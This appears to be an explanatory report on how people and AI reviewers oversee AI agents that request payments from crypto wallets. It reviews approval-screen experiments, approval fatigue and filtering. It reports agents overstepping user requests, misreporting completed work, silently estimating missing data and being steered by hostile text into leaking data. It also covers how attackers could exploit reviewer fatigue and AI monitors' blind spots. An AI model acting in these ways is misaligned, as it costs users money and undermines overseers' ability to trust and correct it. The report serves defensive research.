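Pressure to shorten the list has since grown. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that one researcher argued in late November for dropping everything that doesn't help protect Ethereum against quantum computers. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026) reports that developers agreed on 3 December to remove the upgrade's other main feature. They kept frame transactions, which EIP-7906 needs. They planned to settle the rest of the upgrade within two weeks and were choosing between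 a launch in March or April and one in June or July.

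## What people understand when they review a request

The approval screen for the example swap gives the owner enough information to reject the unlimited allowance, but the owner still has to read it, understand it and act on it. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) studied how wallet users judge signing requests, with two small surveys and then an experiment on a redesigned screen. The requests came from websites, not from AI agents.

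### What wallet users look at

Fifty people answered the first survey, and about three quarters of them had used a wallet for more than a year. Before signing, 78 percent check the token amount and 71 percent check the recipient's address, but respondents rarely look at the network or the expiry time. That routine suits an ordinary payment but misses the end date of an allowance. Sixty-four percent mainly trust a familiar wallet or brand, while 32 percent rely on contract data they could verify.

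In the second survey, 30 people decided whether to sign each of eight simulated MetaMask requests. Twelve would sign a request for unlimited spending and 13 would sign one with a limit, even though the group rated the unlimited request much riskier, at 4.33 out of 5 against 2.93. Even if all 18 people who refused the unlimited request rated its risk at 5, the 12 who would sign it must have given it an average of at least about 3.3, so some of them saw a risk and would sign anyway. Twelve people would sign a phishing request, only two fewer than would sign a harmless login.

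### An experiment with summaries and risk labels

For the main experiment, Qin and Duan built a wallet simulator with two versions of the signing screen. One copied MetaMask's standard screen, and the other added a panel with a plain-language summary of what the signature would do, the important details, and a green, yellow or red risk label. Each participant saw one version and decided on six requests, which the researchers had already classed as low, medium or high risk. The requests appeared in random order, with no time limit and no real money at stake.

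| Request | Risk | Signed with the standard screen | Signed with the summary and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create an NFT | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote on a proposal | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move tokens through a bridge | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Grant an unlimited allowance | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

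Qin and Duan report that correct decisions rose from 67.9 to 84.2 percent with the new screen. People also signed more of the harmless requests, so the improvement did not come just from added caution. The exception was the bridge transfer, whose share of signatures fell by 22 points. Several participants complained that a medium or low rating came without a reason. An owner who sees yellow labels on ordinary transactions may start refusing useful requests.

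The summaries also made the task feel easier. On a scale from 0 to 100, average mental demand fell from 67.8 to 42.6 and frustration from 61.2 to 38.7. Some people still found the panel crowded, and one called it "visually busy". Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People using the standard screen rated their confidence at 3.85 out of 5, although by the paper's count about a third of their decisions were wrong.

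### Problems with the figures

Qin and Duan report that 128 people took part, 64 with each screen, but their percentages fit groups of 52 and 51. For example, 36.5 percent is 19 out of 52, and no whole number of people out of 64 gives that figure. One statistical test also uses a total of 103. Participants' written comments are labeled with numbers up to 64, so Qin and Duan may have dropped some people from the decision figures without explaining why.

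The text and the tables are inconsistent in other places too. The two high-risk requests are tasks 2 and 4 in the text but tasks 5 and 6 in the table, and the second is "Delegate/Vote" in the text but phishing in the table. Average decision times are 46.8 and 53.6 seconds in the text but 52.5 and 53.5 in a table, so the new screen added either about seven seconds or one. The text also reports that both groups were more than 85 percent accurate on the low- and medium-risk requests, although only 61.5 percent of the standard group signed the harmless login.

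The headline scores also do not follow from the table of decisions. If signing counts as correct for the first four requests and refusing counts as correct for the last two, the scores are 65.4 and 78.1 percent. Without the medium-risk requests, for which the paper never defines a correct answer, they are 62.5 and 87.8 percent.

The new screen does better in every version. If the groups had 52 and 51 people, approvals of the unlimited allowance fell from 19 people to five, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The phishing result is weaker. Approvals fell from 17 people to nine, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of one.

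### What happens when a label is wrong

The labels in this experiment were correct, so a participant could have ignored the text, signed everything green, refused everything red and made no mistakes on those requests. Many people seem to have relied on the colours. In the paper's list of comments, 48 participants mention the risk labels and 12 mention the summaries. No group saw the summaries without the labels, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show what people would do if a dangerous request had a green label.

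An experiment at Microsoft Research comes closer to testing that. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong. One display showed the agent's log and screenshots. The other added a list of the task's requirements with check marks, and a list of the agent's assumptions. The check marks were based on the agent's own account, so reviewers saw a green check mark even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

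People who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the added lists, compared with 271 seconds with the plain display. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1 percent with the lists and 72.9 percent without them. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the lists and 3.6 without them. The sample is tiny and the estimate uncertain, but the result suggests that check marks based on an agent's own claims can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

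In a simpler example from an earlier study by the same team, an agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed the log, but the shopping cart contained only two items. A screen that took its list from the cart would have prevented the error.

A missing label can mislead too. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes a survey of 1,354 people on labels for AI-generated images. The labels made people less likely to believe claims illustrated with labelled images, whether the claims were true or false, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images. Payments may be different, but an owner who is used to red labels on dangerous requests could easily take a missing label as a sign of safety. The AI reviewer in Ghosh's tests made a similar mistake when an accurate simulation showed nothing wrong.

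### When an agent has chosen the details

Qin and Duan told participants what they were supposed to be doing, such as logging in to a marketplace. Someone who starts a swap on an exchange's website has the same advantage because they picked the exchange and typed the amount. An owner who tells an agent to swap 1,000 USDC for ETH knows the amount but may never have heard of the exchange, and may not know whether a swap normally needs an allowance. Most wallet users check the amount and the recipient, but those checks don't help much here because the amount is right and the owner has no expected recipient to compare with the one on the screen.

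*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a study in which 22 people worked through web tasks, including shopping, on sites with manipulative designs. They did half the tasks themselves. For the other half, they watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent, Operator, and could stop the playback. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product, and another never saw the alternatives because the agent had already clicked on a product.

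Supervised tasks still went better overall. The paper reports an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows ten improvements, four ties and two declines. The supervisors were not responsible for all of the improvement. When a site slipped an extra item into the cart, 70 percent of people working alone and everyone supervising Operator avoided buying it, but Operator had also avoided it without supervision.

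Agents also fill gaps in their instructions without drawing attention to it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use an agent to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six of 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find a youth price and estimated one. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

Errors of this kind are hard to catch because nothing visibly fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 people checking a coding agent's work readily identified faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling confident. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 303 people worked with agents that researchers had tampered with, including a travel agent that inflated one company's price to favour another.

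### Reviewing plans and purchases

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people supervised an agent through six simulated tasks, two of which involved money. Depending on their group, they could edit the agent's plan, check and correct each action as it happened, do both, or do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old, but the experiment tested the reviewers as much as the agent.

In one task, the agent had to make two currency exchanges, buying 10,000 euros and selling 5,000 dollars. The software could carry out only one action per step, as a tutorial had explained, but the agent's plan put both exchanges into one step, so it would miss one of them. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, 89 and 80 percent of people trusted it, and nobody ended up with both exchanges. Among those who could edit it, only 10 to 13 percent got the right result.

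The plan mentioned both exchanges, so it would have looked complete to most readers. A preview of the final balances would have included only one exchange, and the missing one is easier to notice there than a fault in the plan's structure.

The other money task was to repay a $12,000 credit card debt from savings. The agent's plan was again flawed, and 79 to 89 percent of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it. The result was correct 78 percent of the time when people left the agent alone and 66 to 75 percent when they could intervene, which is not a reliable difference. When the agent's plan for setting alarms was correct, letting people edit it reduced correct results from about 92 percent to 78 percent.

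Checking individual actions clearly helped in only one task, where the agent tended to pick a travel itinerary that didn't match what the user had asked for. Correct results rose from about 5 percent to 23 percent. An owner who finds a fault in a payment request should therefore probably reject it and have the agent propose a new one rather than fix the original by hand.

People also tend to accept actions that go beyond what they asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only the ten that an AI model referred to them. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action,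 then reviewed whatever fell under "ask". The table shows the share of reviewers who approved three of the extra actions, and the average for all seven.

| Action nobody had asked for | Reviewed everything | AI model referred it | Own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
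| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group that wrote rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, then approved two thirds of the extras they were asked about. They felt no less in control than the other groups. Yan cautions that the rules may not have caused the difference, because this group saw only the actions they had chosen to review. Approving an extra isn't always a mistake, since a traveller may want $12 insurance. But the prompts described each action and any cost in plain language, so clear wording alone didn't keep the agent within its instructions.

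### Putting the instruction beside the action

A reviewer can judge an extra more easily if the screen also shows the user's original instruction. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 people and four approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who can't see the instruction or the earlier steps.

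Each person used one screen for 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The tasks covered email, documents and purchasing.

| What the screen contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
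| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The combined statement, which explained that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, may have reduced unsafe approvals further. The adjusted estimate is about eight points fewer, but the 95 percent interval runs from 20 points fewer to four points more. The statement saved about five seconds. It made no difference to approvals when the violation depended on several linked steps. In those cases, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

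The participants were unpaid volunteers, and they saw far more unsafe requests than an owner normally would, so they may have been more alert than someone facing a long run of harmless prompts. Every combined statement was also correct, and Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong one could mislead reviewers. They call for a study to test this.

### Changes to the approval screen

For the example swap, the best-supported change is to show the owner's original instruction at the top of the screen, copied from the wallet's record rather than the agent's explanation. The evidence for the other changes varies in strength.

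| Display choice | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language effect with a risk label | "Example Exchange could withdraw all your USDC" | Large drop in approvals of an unlimited allowance, with correct labels |
| Instruction beside the action | "You asked: swap 1,000 USDC for ETH" | Fewer unsafe approvals, though the same screen also added the agent's history |
| Combined effect of all the actions | "After the swap, the exchange could still take 7,400 USDC" | Faster decisions, and probably fewer unsafe approvals |
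| Reason for every label | "High risk: the swap needs only 1,000 USDC" | Requests from participants, but no test |
| "Not checked" where a label is missing | "No risk check ran for this token" | Indirect, from labels on images |
| The agent's assumptions and rejected options | "Chosen from three exchanges for the best price" | Participants liked seeing assumptions, but accuracy barely improved |
| Mark on anything the owner didn't request | "You didn't ask for this allowance" | A reasonable response to Yan's results, but untested |

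Users would probably complain that a screen with all of these is crowded, a complaint Qin and Duan also heard. The instruction, the combined effect and any warning should come first, and the technical details can go behind a link. The risk label, like the amounts and names on the screen, has to come from the wallet's own checks.

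## Deciding which requests a person should see

In the experiments on approval screens, people judged between 6 and 18 requests in one sitting, and at least a third of those requests were risky or went beyond the instructions. An owner whose agent pays every day would see many more requests, nearly all of them harmless. After approving enough of these, the owner may start to click "Approve" without reading, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. It comes partly from tiredness and partly from *habituation*, a weakening response to something seen many times. Asking about every payment can therefore protect the owner less than asking about a few.

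### Experiments on repeated warnings

Researchers studied habituation to computer warnings long before AI agents could spend money. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to measure it in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. They found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with each further viewing.

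In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people answer the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed the text in one field. The share of people who responded to the change was about a third as large after many repetitions as after a few. Some designs meant to draw attention to the text also lost their effect with repetition. The two that stayed effective forced people to interact with the changed field. A wallet could similarly require the owner to type the amount of a large payment, though this would be tiresome for small ones.

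Habituation also occurs when people see warnings at everyday rates. In a three-week field experiment, 102 students installed apps on their own phones and saw about five permission warnings a day. They had instructions to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. At first they refused 87 percent of those apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55 percent, and students whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76 percent. Nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a forbidden app, so some students may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. An owner who approves hundreds of harmless payments could draw the same conclusion.

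### What users of coding agents approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, later reported 97 percent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9 percent of them.

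A test with planted commands is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

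The decline fits approval fatigue, but the testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fewer prompts alone wouldn't have made them careful reviewers. They also had less to lose in a test environment than they would with their own code. The comparison favours a feature that Anthropic sells, but that commercial interest doesn't easily explain such a large gap.

Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents that handle files. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the problem, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects.

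### How far payments resemble commands

With payment requests, as with a coding agent's approval prompts, the agent has chosen the details, most requests are routine, and a harmful one may look like the rest. Raw calldata is at least as hard to read as a long command.

A decoded payment shows an amount and a payee, which most people understand and many already check. People may also take more care with their own money than a paid tester takes with a practice project. They usually have fewer requests to review, too. Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, while an agent that makes 200 payments a month would produce fewer than seven requests a day even if the owner had to approve every payment. A trading agent, though, could easily produce dozens or hundreds a day.

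A mistaken blockchain payment is also harder to undo than a deleted file, which a developer can often restore from an earlier version. The coding figures are a reason to test how well people review payments, but they are a poor estimate of the results.

### What a filter changes

Suppose a trading agent makes 40 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. An owner who reviews every request would see a harmful one about every 25 days, among 999 harmless ones.

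Now suppose a filter forwards 5 percent of the requests to the owner and lets the rest go ahead. The forwarded requests include 80 percent of the harmful ones:

requests forwarded = 40 × 5% = 2 a day

harmful requests forwarded = 0.04 × 80% = 0.032 a day

harmful share of what the owner sees = 0.032 ÷ 2 = 1.6%

The owner's workload falls by 95 percent, and each request the owner still sees is 16 times as likely to be harmful. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median time on the best screen was 33 seconds per request. At that rate, the daily review takes about one minute instead of 22. But a fifth of the harmful requests, about one every 125 days, now go through without the owner seeing them.

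Filtering prevents more harm only if the owner's reviewing improves enough to make up for the harmful requests the filter doesn't forward. This filter forwards 80 percent of harmful requests, so an owner who would catch 60 percent of them when reviewing all 40 requests must catch 75 percent of the forwarded ones to stop as many (80% × 75% = 60%). If the owner already catches more than 80 percent, the filter can save time but can't prevent more harm.

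If the coding figures applied here and a lighter workload only restored reviewers to the 17 percent that Anthropic's testers caught early in a session, a filter that forwarded suspicious requests to a reviewer would catch 80% × 17% = 13.6% of the harmful ones, no better than the testers' average without a filter. A filter that refused the suspicious requests itself would stop 80 percent of the harmful ones, but it would also block almost two harmless requests a day. It makes sense to refuse clearly dangerous requests and forward only the doubtful ones.

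In Yan's experiment, an AI model served as this kind of filter. It cleared eight of the agent's 18 actions and referred ten to people, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. People still approved those seven 46 percent of the time.

The right number of requests to forward depends on how many a person can review carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20 percent. The actions came from a set of 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately difficult. When the filter forwarded every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when it forwarded 64 percent of the actions. This improvement follows directly from the assumed decline in reliability, as Turan acknowledges, so the simulation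 doesn't show how many wallet requests a real person can review carefully.

The same simulation shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful action among harmless ones. If the filter forwards 88 percent of the harmless actions, an attacker who adds 50 of them has a 40 percent chance of success. If it forwards 26 percent, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100. A wallet could defend against this by limiting how many approval requests an agent may make in a day.

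The 80 percent figure also depends on the mix of harmful requests staying the same. An attacker who finds a kind of payment the filter misses can repeat it, so several could go through in an hour instead of one every 125 days. Payments that nobody reviews therefore need a spending cap as well.

Filtering may also make owners worse at reviewing over time. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automation wears down the skills and attention that oversight requires. An owner who sees only two requests a day may forget what an ordinary payment looks like. The paper recommends that organisations train reviewers to recognise fatigue and rotate the job among several people.

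### Alternatives to asking each time

A wallet can also reduce the number of approval requests in other ways, each of which leaves some losses possible.

| Method | What it costs | Losses that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Act, then notify the owner | More messages to read | The first bad payment, if nobody can reverse it |
| Delay, with a chance to cancel | Waiting, and perhaps a worse price | Anything the owner doesn't notice in time |
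| Group requests | Waiting for the next batch | A bad item in a long list |
| Approve a budget or plan once | Care in setting the limits | Everything the limits allow |
| Require two people | A second person's time | Mistakes that both people make |
| Use an AI model as first reader | Some harmless payments blocked | Whatever the model misses |

**Notification** works best for payments that someone can reverse, such as a refundable card purchase. After a blockchain payment, a notice still lets the owner freeze the agent before it makes another. But frequent notices can make important warnings less effective. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people who had become used to a frequent non-security notification paid less attention to a single security warning and were less likely to follow it. The size of the effect depended on how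 similar the two looked, so a wallet's approval screen should look quite different from its payment notices.

**A delay** lets the payment go ahead unless the owner cancels it. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions. A countdown is risky as the only check on irreversible actions because an attacker can start it while the owner is asleep. MetaMask's Agent Wallet instead waits for the owner's answer. A wallet could also add a delay after approval, so an owner who clicked out of habit has time to reconsider. This delay would do little harm to a change of ownership, but a swap might fail because the price had moved.

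**Grouping** requests can reveal a pattern that is hard to see when they arrive separately, such as a $600 payment split into four parts. It doesn't reduce the reading, since 40 requests in an evening list still take 22 minutes to review with care, and a single "Approve all" button makes it easy for the owner to skip the review. People may also dislike leaving everything to the end. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points. This is evidence about preference, and confirming at intermediate points might not improve the owner's accuracy.

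**Approving a plan or budget** replaces many small decisions with one larger one, which people seem to take more seriously. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. But users probably reject some plans for their quality rather than their safety, and people in the plan-editing experiment described earlier often trusted faulty plans.

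The limits also have to be narrow. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. In Anthropic's data, 43 percent of active command-line users had written rules that seemed limited to one programming language but allowed almost any command. "Don't ask again for this exchange" could be just as broad if it sets no maximum amount or end date. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, add that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A wallet can use repeated approvals to suggest a rule, such as allowing small payments to one familiar supplier, but the owner should have to confirm it.

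Two reviewers help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each independently catches 80 percent of harmful requests and either can refuse, only 4 percent get through. If each catches 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, about 75 percent get through. These figures don't hold when both people see the same false screen, as Bybit's signers did, or when the second assumes the first has checked. Requiring two people is practical for a company's large transfers, but most individuals have no second reviewer.

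**An AI model can review requests first**, and it doesn't get tired. Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, so neither can persuade it to approve. But this also means it can't tell where the agent got a detail such as an account number. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000, but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A wallet's AI reviewer could make the same mistake by treating an approved $50 payment to a supplier as consent to a $5,000 one.

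When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the agent normally looks for another way to finish the task. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. These limits would be too lenient for payments. If a misled agent tried three harmful payments, each with an independent 17 percent chance of passing, there would be a 43 percent chance that at least one got through. A wallet should involve the owner after the first serious block.

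*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often only let users choose between many prompts and an AI reviewer they can barely control. Another reason for caution is that an AI reviewer missed many attacks on a wallet in Ghosh's tests.

### The dispute over how often to ask

Companies that sell agent wallets often argue, as Coinbase did when it launched its Agentic Wallets, that requiring approval at every step defeats the purpose of an agent. The argument is strong for a trading agent. The owner would have to be available at any hour, prices would move during each wait, and an owner who received 40 requests a day would probably give them little attention. But if spending caps replace approval requests, a cap high enough for active trading may put most of the account at risk.

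Approving every payment, as ChatGPT Wallet requires, is reasonable for someone who buys a few things a week and can read each request with care. A trader has too many requests to do that. Much of the disagreement about which requests a person should see comes from this difference in volume.

Some take a middle position and want a person to confirm only large or unusual actions. MetaMask's Guard Mode and the Legal Context Protocol's suggested rules for buyers work this way, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This lets the owner focus on the actions where a mistake would cost most. But "unusual" is hard to define, because the three-dollar licence key scam was small and a dishonest exchange can take a little from each of many ordinary trades. The first payment to any payee should count as unusual whatever its size, and so should any new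 allowance that outlasts the trade it was for.

On 22 February 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin defined security as keeping what a system does close to what its user intends, ForkLog reports. He argued that perfect security is impossible because intent is so hard to specify. Even "send 1 ETH to Bob" depends on who Bob is, which no formula can define, and the wallet may have the wrong key for him.

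Buterin proposes that users express the same intention in several overlapping ways, and that the wallet act only if these agree. The user requests an action, sees a simulation of its effects, and then confirms or cancels. Spending limits, approval by several keys, and post-conditions add further checks. An AI model can also judge whether a request looks normal for that user. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Floats Simulated Transactions to Rethink Crypto Security* (2026), he said that a model should never be the only judge of intent. He also said that good security doesn't mean more clicks, and that low-risk actions should be easy or automatic while dangerous ones should be hard.

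Combining checks lets fewer harmful requests through but stops more harmless ones. If five checks each catch half of all harmful requests, and their mistakes are independent, about 3 percent of harmful requests pass all five. If each check also wrongly objects to 1 percent of harmless requests, together they stop about 5 percent of them, or about two a day for an agent that makes 40 requests a day.

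Real checks are less independent than that. A simulation, a spending rule and an AI reviewer may all rely on the same false token price, and a person who approves out of habit checks very little. Overlapping checks are most useful when they draw on different information. In the example swap, the unlimited allowance passes both the balance preview and the minimum-return check, but it conflicts with the owner's instruction to swap only 1,000 USDC.

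The Defiant's *Vitalik Buterin proposes new standard for Ethereum wallets* reports that Buterin had earlier proposed giving each account two keys, one for low-level operations and one for high-value operations. An agent could hold the first key and its owner the second. A mistaken filter could then let through a bad small payment, but a large transfer would still need the owner's signature.
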